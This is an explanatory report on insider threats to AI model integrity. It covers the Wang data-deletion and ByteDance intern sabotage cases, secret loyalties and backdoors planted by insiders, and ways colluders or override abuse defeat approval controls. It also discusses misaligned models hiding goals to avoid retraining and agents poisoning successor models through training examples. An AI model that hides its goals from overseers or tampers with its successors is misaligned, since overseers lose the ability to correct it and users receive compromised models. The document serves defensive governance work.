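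Security specialists call someone with this kind of access an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes a US government definition that includes harm insiders do "wittingly or unwittingly", so it covers careless engineers as well as spies.

A list can also be out of date. 星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes a Beijing engineer surnamed Wang whose department moved its data to new servers in the summer of 2024. The department told staff three times that they would lose access to the old servers, but Wang's old password still worked. On 3 September he logged in and used the highest administrator rights to start deleting another department's files. The command ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff stopped it. It destroyed 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models the company had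 developed itself.

Wang said he had thought the files were useless. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted the space to run an acquaintance's model on his employer's computers. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court dismissed his appeal. The company could have prevented this by closing the old accounts on the day of the move, but that would not have restrained anyone in the other department, because they were still authorised to change those files.

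### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of its models that summer. According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), the company said that its online operations and other commercial projects were unaffected. It also said that rumours of 8,000 affected GPUs and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated.

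ByteDance dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, in August and sued him in a Beijing district court in November. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the company wanted 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that suing an intern for so much is unusual in China.

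The court found that Tian had broken his contract and ordered him to forfeit his wages and pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had asked for, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays a Bloomberg report. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

*田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises Tian's own account, which he gave in a podcast on 12 October 2026. He said another intern had been shutting down colleagues' programs to take over their computing power, and the team's leader had not dealt with complaints. Tian had GPT write a program that stopped or froze the other intern's jobs, and used it about five times in about ten days. He admitted this was wrong but rejected the word "poisoning".

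The same day, former teammates published a report alleging a much longer campaign. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises the report, dating the first interference to March 2024 and the last to 30 July. It stresses that these are one side's claims, which Tian had not publicly answered when the article appeared. 凤凰网 looked into three of the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on one of the affected projects, so they were probably there, but this doesn't confirm what they say Tian did.

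The versions describe different kinds of attack. Stopping a job attacks availability, because it deprives someone of the use of a computer. ByteDance's lawsuit alleges that Tian altered code, which would be an attack on integrity, and a worse one if the altered training appeared to run normally.

Tian's defence also shows that having permission to do something does little to settle whether doing it is proper. When asked whether he had done the same thing as the other intern, he said no, because the other intern had administrator rights and was more open about it. If this is true, the access list allowed a newly arrived intern to stop anyone's work, and Tian was complaining that an authorised person had behaved improperly.

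The former teammates say they spent over two months looking for faults in the hardware and software while Tian attended their daily meetings about the problem. They say login records helped to identify him only at the end of July. If so, the evidence existed earlier, but the team was checking its logs for technical faults rather than sabotage. When training keeps failing for no clear reason, a company should have someone outside the team examine the access records and keep the findings out of the team's chat.

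### Could an insider make a model loyal to himself?

The harm in the ByteDance case was limited to research inside one team. *AI Integrity* gives more weight to the risk that an insider trains a model to serve him, which it calls a secret loyalty. An ordinary backdoor is inactive until triggered, but a model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would pursue the insider's interests in whatever work it was doing, choosing its own methods and hiding them. If government departments used such a model to draft policy, it could bias their advice in the insider's favour for years.

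In an earlier essay, Banerjee bases the argument on the assumptions that training can reliably give a model a chosen disposition and that it is difficult to prove a model has that disposition. If both are true, an insider could give a model a loyalty that nobody else would find. Banerjee finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly unsure of them, and would like to see a survey of alignment researchers. He adds that a loyal model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, so it might persist after the insider leaves.

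Executives are a particular worry because, according to *AI Integrity*, they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review them. Junior engineers have none of these powers, but they work directly with training data and weights and attract less attention.

The two assumptions are in tension. If it is hard to prove that a model has a disposition, the insider will also find it hard to confirm that he has instilled the right one. A model that can deceive his colleagues might deceive him too. He has an advantage over them because he knows what to look for, but he would still be risking a great deal on a training method he could not fully test.

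Another objection is that today's models can't do this. Banerjee agrees that they lack the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for someone, but he expects models to gain these abilities soon. He also has doubts about simpler backdoors, because one that activates in all American software would probably show up in testing before release, and one that needs an obscure phrase would affect few users.

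An executive would also need accomplices, because the head of a large company probably can't assemble a dataset and run a training job alone. Any engineer who helps could report the executive. This is a safeguard today, but it weakens as AI agents take over the engineering, because an agent may do the work without asking what it is for.

Secret loyalty may also be hard to define. *AI Integrity* points out that news networks already enforce editorial policies and companies control what employees say. A company may openly decide that its chatbot should recommend its own products. A practical rule is to require a written purpose for every training run and approval from someone who wouldn't benefit from the run. An executive who wanted a loyal model would then have to persuade the approver or lie in a document that others could later check against the data.

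Fear of prosecution may not deter everyone. *AI Integrity* says that US espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but that courts have not yet tested the main computer-crime statute against employees who subvert a model using access they were given. Better controls are useful even to someone who doesn't accept the whole argument about secret loyalties, because they also stop an employee from quietly relabelling a few thousand pictures.

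### Dividing up a training run and a release

Separation of duties means that an insider needs at least one accomplice. If the image-sharing site grew enough to train its own language model, it could divide the work as follows.

| Step | Who proposes it | Who approves it | What carries it out | Who reads the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a dataset | Data engineer | Engineer on another team, who checks the source | Storage system, which keeps every old version | Security staff |
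| Change training code or settings | Developer | Second developer, chosen by the software | Build system | Security staff |
| Start a run that may lead to a release | Project leader | Someone who doesn't report to the project leader | Training system, which accepts only approved data and code | Auditor outside the project |
| Release a model | Project team | Head of testing and a security engineer | Release system, the only holder of the signing key | Auditor outside the project |
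| Change the list of approvers | Department manager | Head of security and a second manager | Account system, which alerts all existing approvers | Auditor outside the project |

No person holds the signing key. The release system signs a checkpoint only when it finds both approvals. This shifts the risk to the system's administrators, since anyone who can rewrite its rules can sign anything. The company can reduce this risk by splitting the administrator's credential into three parts and requiring any two of them to make a change.

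The other rows offer little protection without the last one. A manager who can add names to the list of approvers can create a fake account and use it to approve her own proposal. She could also temporarily add a friend to approve it, then remove him before anybody looked.

The people who read the records should not be able to edit them, and should not work for the people whose actions they check. They also need the training data. Banerjee suggests running the entire training set back through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. This would take a lot of computing, and the company might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. It also works only if the archive still holds what the model was trained on, so an engineer who could add poisoned documents before a run and delete them from the archive afterwards would escape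 the test.

### Accomplices and emergencies

Two colluding people can defeat a two-person rule if one proposes a change and the other approves it. This is easiest when the proposer picks the approver. If the software chooses at random among 49 colleagues, one of whom is the accomplice, the chance of picking the accomplice is about 2 per cent. But the proposer could withdraw each proposal that goes to an honest reviewer and submit it again. Over 30 attempts, the chance of reaching the accomplice at least once rises to 46 per cent. The software should therefore keep the same reviewer for a resubmitted change and show the auditor every withdrawn proposal.

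Requiring a third person makes collusion harder, but each extra approver may pay less attention because they assume the others have read the change. The company can address this by giving each approver a different job. For a dataset, one could confirm who supplied the data and another could test a small model trained on it. An insider would then have to corrupt two different checks.

Sometimes the accomplice doesn't know he is one. An employee who finds a colleague's computer unlocked can use it to approve his own change. A manager can tell a subordinate that a release is urgent and should be approved before she reads it. An approver whose salary and promotion depend on the proposer isn't independent, regardless of the access list, so the third row of the table requires someone outside the project leader's chain of command.

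An emergency override lets one person skip approval. Companies need something like it because a faulty moderation model might delete thousands of harmless pictures an hour while the second approver is asleep. But an insider can also use the override, and may be able to create the emergency. For example, someone who can crash the moderation service at night can then restore it with a model they chose.

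The site can limit the damage by restricting what the override can do. As with prompts, one person could restore the last approved model but not install a new one. For repairs that need new code, the override could last an hour and alert the auditor when it begins. Somebody who took no part in the repair should then review every change by the end of the next working day, and undo any that nobody can explain. If engineers use the override 20 times a month because normal approval takes too long, the auditor will learn to ignore the alerts.

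Long training runs are especially exposed because, when a job keeps failing, engineers log in to many machines at all hours and patch code by hand, which makes unusual access look normal. According to 虎嗅网, ByteDance's engineers worked in three shifts around the clock during the disruption. One remedy is to rebuild each repaired machine from approved files before it rejoins the job, so that only approved patches survive.

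A chief executive may be able to abolish the rule altogether, because no arrangement inside a company can fully bind the person who appoints everybody in it. The company can still stop her from overriding the rule secretly by sending the board or an outside auditor a notice that no employee can suppress. It can also require her to give her reasons in writing.

### What does this cost, and do laboratories do it?

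Approval takes time from both the requester and the reviewer. If researchers start 40 experiments a day and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing takes nearly seven hours, almost an engineer's whole working day. A company can exempt small experiments and apply the two-person rule only to runs that may lead to a release. It then needs a rule that if an exempt experiment turns out unexpectedly well, someone reviews its data and code before other work builds on it. Otherwise the exemption becomes the easiest route into production.

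*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study on keeping research ideas secret, defines five levels of security. The first two consist of standard good practice and impose little burden. The third adds programmes against insider threats, and the RAND team thinks it is achievable within an ordinary corporate structure. The fourth and fifth may include government-style vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and would probably change how a company works.

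Some of these measures could conflict with integrity. The study recommends compartmentalisation, where each employee sees only part of the work, to keep ideas secret. But a reviewer who sees only part of a training pipeline may approve a change that looks harmless there and causes problems elsewhere. A company that wants both secrecy and integrity needs a few reviewers who can see across the pipeline.

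Less is public about what laboratories do in practice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its stronger security measures included two-party authorisation for access to model weights and an enhanced process for managing changes. A rule about access to weights mainly guards against theft, and someone can poison a dataset or alter a training script without opening the weights file.

The RAND researchers suggest that most leading developers may already have the measures in RAND's lower levels, but they don't claim to have verified this. Banerjee is less confident. He wouldn't be surprised if developers were moving too fast to look at the checkpoints and error measurements they routinely save, which would expose crude tampering with weights. A buyer or regulator should therefore ask a laboratory for evidence that the controls operate, such as how many changes reviewers rejected last quarter and how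 many went through an override.

### When an AI agent writes the change

Two-person approval depends on the second person keeping up with the first. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. *AI Integrity* cites Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and said that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025.

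These figures measure who writes the code, but not how carefully anyone reads it. Suppose people now write a fifth of a company's code. If they still write as much as they used to, the total has grown fivefold, and the same reviewers must spend five times as long reviewing or a fifth of the time on each line. If the total hasn't grown, people are writing less and have more time to review. Most companies are probably somewhere in between, since they buy coding agents to produce more.

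Reviewing an agent's change also differs from reviewing a colleague's. A reviewer can ask a colleague why she made the change that way, and knows which mistakes she tends to make. An agent can fluently explain any line, including a wrong one. Its code is usually tidy, so the reviewer can no longer rely on untidiness as a sign to slow down. A tired reviewer who has approved 50 good changes in a row is likely to skim the next.

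A company can test whether reviewers still check changes carefully before approving them. As with filters and labellers, it could plant harmless faults in proposed changes, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove them all afterwards. If reviewers find 18 of 20 faults in short changes but only 6 of 20 in long ones, the company has a reason to limit the size of changes. It can also record how long each review takes, because someone who approves an 800-line change in 40 seconds has not read it.

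Since nobody can read every change with equal care, the site should decide which changes need a person's full attention. Two people should closely read any change to the rule that turns reports into labels, however busy they are. A change to the colour of a button can be approved by automated tests alone. The agent must not decide which category its change belongs in, and neither should the person who asked for it.

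Another model can help review changes. *AI Integrity* suggests that government employees use models from several developers to check each other's work, so that one compromised developer doesn't corrupt everything. Using different developers matters because two copies of the same model may share a blind spot or a backdoor. Two agents that take instructions from the same engineer shouldn't count as two approvers. For the two-person rule, the engineer who gave an agent its task should count as the author, and a different person should approve the result. Otherwise, one engineer could ask an agent for a change, approve it, and appear in the record only as a reviewer.

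### Whose authority does an agent use?

The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it use an engineer's account. The agent can then do everything the engineer can, including things its task doesn't require, and the log records all of it under her name. If the agent deletes a dataset, an investigator can't tell whether the engineer deleted it herself, she told the agent to delete it, or the agent acted without her instructions.

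Each agent should therefore have its own identity, and the record should also name the person it is working for. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a fault in the code that counts reports. The system creates an identity for this task and gives it permission to read the moderation code and propose changes to one part of it until five o'clock. The agent can't merge its own changes, edit labels or open the weights. The permission expires at five, so anyone who steals the credential that evening can't use it. Sigstore applies the same idea by issuing short-lived certificates.

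Giving agents their own permissions creates a problem that Norm Hardy called the confused deputy in 1988. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a directory that contained a company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's permissions.

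An agent at the image-sharing site could make the same mistake. A moderator may edit labels but may not change how many reports a picture needs. If she asks an agent to lower the number from five to one, and the agent's account has permission to edit that setting, she has got round the access list simply by asking. To prevent this, the system can allow an action only if it is permitted in all three respects:

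allowed actions = P(person) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task)

P(person) is the set of actions that the person giving the order may take, P(agent) is the set that the agent may ever take, and P(task) is the set that the task requires. The moderator's request fails because changing the setting isn't in P(person). When an agent hands part of its work to another agent, the second should receive no more permissions than the first had. Each handoff should also keep the name of the person who gave the original order, so that it's clear on whose behalf the last agent acted.

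Narrow permissions are inconvenient because an agent working overnight may stop when its access expires or when it needs a file that nobody anticipated. Teams respond by granting wider permissions for longer, as they do with human colleagues, and the exceptions accumulate. It helps if an agent can request one extra permission and continue with other work until someone answers. Even perfectly chosen permissions only limit where an agent can make a bad change, so Priya's agent can still write a subtle error into the code it was told to fix.

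### Agents as insiders

Pistillo and colleagues argue that an AI model used by a government agency meets the definition of an insider, because it has authorised access and can use that access to do harm, either by pursuing goals its developers did not intend or by mistake. They point out that most rules against insider threats refer to "a person" or "personnel", so an agency could follow them faithfully and never consider the model.

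They call the risks from models and people "functionally indistinguishable", which goes too far. Wang went to prison and Tian lost his wages, which can deter other engineers but not a model. According to *AI Integrity*, a misaligned model that is caught faces retraining, modification or decommissioning, and that prospect may lead a model that acts to preserve its goals to hide them better. A company can test a model in thousands of situations before giving it access, which it can't do with a new employee, but any fault in the model will be in every copy. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that bad behaviour in a contrived test doesn't mean a model will behave that way in real use.

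The case for treating agents as insiders is strongest when they help to train other models. *AI Integrity* notes that many companies aim to automate AI research, which would give a misaligned model many opportunities to tamper with its successor. The experiments on subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer suggest that an agent could do this without changing any code, through the training examples it writes or selects.

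Separation of duties can apply here too. One model could write the examples, a model from another developer could select among them, and a person could approve the instructions given to both. This costs more than having the company's best model do everything, and may give worse results if the second model has poorer judgement. If the company has only one model good enough both to write and to select, people will have to select the examples, at least for a random sample large enough to show whether the model's choices differ from theirs.

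## What do laws and standards require?

Few laws require a company to control who changes its models. The main ones apply to developers of the largest models or to systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, so they probably wouldn't cover the image-sharing site. Official guidance is meant for more organisations but is voluntary.

### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 under the state's default rule for new statutes. Its main duties apply to any "large frontier developer". The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

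Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company uses cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The word "modification" makes this an integrity rule as well as a rule against theft, and "internal" parties include employees.

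Legislators let each developer choose its own practices. One company could promise that two people will approve every checkpoint and a third will check its hash, while another could promise only to restrict access to its servers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that doesn't follow its own framework. This gives companies a reason to promise little, since a strict rule is easier to break than a vague one. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of any covered company's annual revenue, though a company that breaks a public promise about security may lose more than that if customers leave.

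The statute doesn't define "unreleased", so its scope is unclear when a company sells a model as an online service but keeps the weights to itself. The rule covers the copy in service if "unreleased" refers to the weights, but if it refers to the model, the rule stops applying at launch, when a tampered copy could reach every customer. The first reading seems better because the rule also forbids unauthorised transfer, which matters for as long as the weights are secret.

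It is also unclear whether data poisoning counts as unauthorised modification of weights, because the attacker changes them only indirectly, through an authorised training run. The ten topics don't include training data, labels or prompts, so an unauthorised prompt change like the one xAI reported in May 2025 would fall outside the rule on weights, however large the developer.

Developers have to provide fairly little evidence, and they don't have to publish approvals, hashes or logs. They must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and give reasons for it. The statute requires them to review the framework every year but to update it only "as appropriate", although Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a duty to update it every year. Developers may also redact details to protect their trade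 secrets or cybersecurity, if they keep the full version for five years.

Unauthorised modification of weights is a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or bodily injury, and the developer then has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer that finds and removes a backdoor before anyone is hurt does not have to report it under this definition. The definition in the act's whistleblower chapter also includes damage to property.

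That chapter may do more for integrity than the reporting rule. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents when they tell the attorney general that the company has broken the act. If an executive orders staff to ignore the published rule on changing weights, one of these employees can report the order without the executive's consent.

### New York's RAISE Act

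New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. It uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and repeats that law's wording on unreleased weights, so it has the same gaps, but New York will enforce it differently.

New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. A bare statement that the company restricts access might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they have good reason to believe it happened, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further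 rules, so it could later ask for more specific evidence.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the original figures were ten times as high.

A federal challenge could overturn either law. President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that these two could be prime targets.

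### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike either state law, the EU's AI Act explicitly protects training data. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, their makers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", meaning attacks on "pre-trained components used in training", such as a downloaded model that a company adapts.

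The phrase "third parties" seems to exclude the maker's own staff, but the sentence on poisoning has no such limit. A cautious company would therefore assume it must also guard against an employee who adds poisoned examples.

Article 15 separately requires makers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. On the image-sharing site, this can happen without an attacker. If the classifier wrongly passes a violent picture, people may share it widely without reporting it, and the site's software then labels it benign. The next classifier learns from that label and becomes more likely to pass similar pictures.

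Article 15 is much less specific about evidence. Makers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article doesn't say who must approve a change to the data or what record the change should leave. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives this delay as one reason complying had become harder than expected.

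Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration, originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved this date to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For systems built into products that already have EU safety rules, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same dates.

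The amendment also created a second way to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The EU will treat a high-risk system as meeting them if it also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that act. This spares companies a duplicate assessment, but whether anyone looks closely for poisoned data will depend on how assessors apply the Cyber Resilience Act.

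Inspectors may ask for records that Article 15 doesn't mention, such as who changed a dataset and who approved the change. The EU's AI Office now supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. Its officials can enter a company's premises, examine data and records, and order the company to keep documents. A company that had logged its dataset changes and approvals would be much better placed than one that had to reconstruct them from memory.

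### The EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that these rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025 and that enforcement is due to start a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by another method.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. It doesn't apply to AI systems, so a business that builds a moderation service on somebody else's model isn't its target. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art.

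*Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the security measures. Signatories must protect their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life to prevent "unauthorized releases, access, or theft", and must address risks from insiders. Keeping unauthorised people away from the weights also prevents them from altering the file, but it doesn't protect against poisoned web pages. Nor does it stop an engineer from misusing her authorised access, though the insider measures might catch her.

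### The 2025 guidance on data security

The most detailed instructions on training data are in a guidance sheet published in May 2025 (NSA, 2025). The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cyber agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

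The agencies recommend signing the original version of every dataset and having each later revision signed by the person who made it. A separate ledger, in which nobody can edit old entries, should record where the data came from and every change to it. Even a routine change, such as cropping a picture, should add a new entry.

Suppose a moderator at the image-sharing site changes a picture's label from "violent" to "benign". Under this scheme she signs the revision, and the old label stays in the database. If an intruder later changes the label back without a valid signature, the training program finds the mismatch when it checks the database before the next run. The agencies advise stopping training at that point and auditing the whole database.

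They also apply the same security standards to user feedback as to training data, and list datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback among those that need signatures. This covers much of the data from users' reports and shares on the site, though a signature doesn't show whether a user was honest.

The weakest recommendation is that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier could truthfully sign such a certificate for the Phantom Transfer datasets, whose poison remained after screening by a judge model that was given a description of the attack. The certificate would still help a buyer recover costs from a supplier who knew about a problem and hid it.

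The sheet's ten general practices also don't require a second person to approve each change. Following them would let an investigator identify an engineer who had added a batch of false labels, but wouldn't have stopped her from adding them.

### Approving future changes in advance

Most of these texts do not specify what should happen when an approved model changes every month. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. The plan contains a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

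Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The numbers are invented, but the procedure would go roughly as follows.

1. **The company describes the changes.** It plans to retrain the model twice a year, partly on X-rays from makes of scanner that were missing from the original data. It doesn't propose to detect any other disease.
2. **It sets out the protocol.** This covers how staff will collect and label the new X-rays, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The company will test each version on 500 X-rays of collapsed lungs that it keeps out of training. It will release a version only if the model finds at least 92 per cent of them overall and 90 per cent for each make of scanner. A similar limit applies to false alarms.
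3. **It assesses the effects.** Better results on one make of scanner could come with worse results on another, so the company explains how the separate limits would catch this.
4. **The FDA reviews the plan.** If it authorises the device with the plan, the company may make the listed changes without asking again.
5. **The company retrains and tests.** The new version finds 466 of the 500 collapsed lungs, or 93.2 per cent, but only 88 of the 100 from one make of scanner. It fails, and hospitals keep the old version. After further training it finds 94 of those 100 and meets all the other limits, so the company can release it.

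If the company later wants the software to detect pneumonia, the plan doesn't cover this and the usual rules on review apply.

The FDA in effect approves a method instead of each result, much as Clark and Wilson had a trusted person certify a procedure. Similarly, the image-sharing site's head of moderation policy could approve monthly retraining in advance, provided that each label came from at least five accounts and the new classifier passed tests on every subject. Lowering the minimum to one account would be outside the plan and need a new decision.

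A plan like this is only as good as its tests, which could miss a backdoor. Anyone who can edit the test images or the pass marks can get a bad version released without breaking the plan, so both need at least as much protection as the model. The company should also limit how many times it may retrain and retest, because with enough attempts a mediocre version will eventually pass by luck.

### Which assets do the texts leave out?

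| Text | Weights | Prompts | Training data | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Unreleased weights, against unauthorised modification or transfer | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Pre-trained components; finished weights only under the general rule against outsiders | Only under the same general rule | Named, against data poisoning | Not named, but arguably part of the training data set |
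| EU code of practice | Models, against unauthorised release, access or theft | Not in the security aim | Not in the security aim | Not in the security aim |
| May 2025 data security sheet | Mainly through suppliers' assurances about third-party models | Not in the ten practices | Hashes, signatures and a permanent ledger | Signed feedback datasets; user feedback held to the same standard |

Prompts are the largest gap in the laws and standards, even though a change to one can reach users within minutes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre lists prompts among the assets to protect in its guidelines for secure AI development, but British companies don't have to follow those guidelines. The agency also helped write a sheet of ten practices, none of which covers prompts.

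A large developer could close the gap for itself by adding a rule on prompts to the framework it publishes in California. It would then have to follow that rule or risk a penalty, so customers have a good reason to ask for one, though the developer also has a fairly good reason to refuse.

### Is there an equivalent of RAND's security levels?

In a 2024 report on protecting model weights, the research organisation RAND defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should stop the most capable states even when they make stealing the weights a top priority. A company can use the levels to decide how much protection it needs, and a customer can ask which level the company has reached.

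Banerjee and Aarne claim in *AI Integrity* that integrity has no equivalent framework that "maps the threat landscape, defines security levels, or provides concrete defensive guidance". The last part is too strong, because the May 2025 sheet gives companies concrete guidance on what to sign, when to check the signature and what to do if the check fails, although it covers mainly data. The claim about security levels holds, since none of the texts in the table defines them.

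Following RAND's scale also gives some protection against tampering, because an intruder who can't reach the weights can't copy or overwrite them. It is less useful against people who tamper only by publishing web pages or rating answers.

The lowest level of an integrity scale could protect against honest mistakes and users who open a few false accounts. A middle level would stop one dishonest employee, and a higher one would stop two who collude or a foreign intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary frameworks for AI security. Such a framework could gain some legal force, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards. A developer that included a level from the NIST framework in its own published framework would have to meet it.

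Integrity levels would be harder to verify than levels for theft, because theft has a clear meaning. Somebody either has a copy of the weights or doesn't. A company could operate every control at the highest integrity level and still train on poisoned data that nobody knows how to recognise. A customer would know from the level how hard it is to tamper with the model, but couldn't be sure that nobody had tampered with it.
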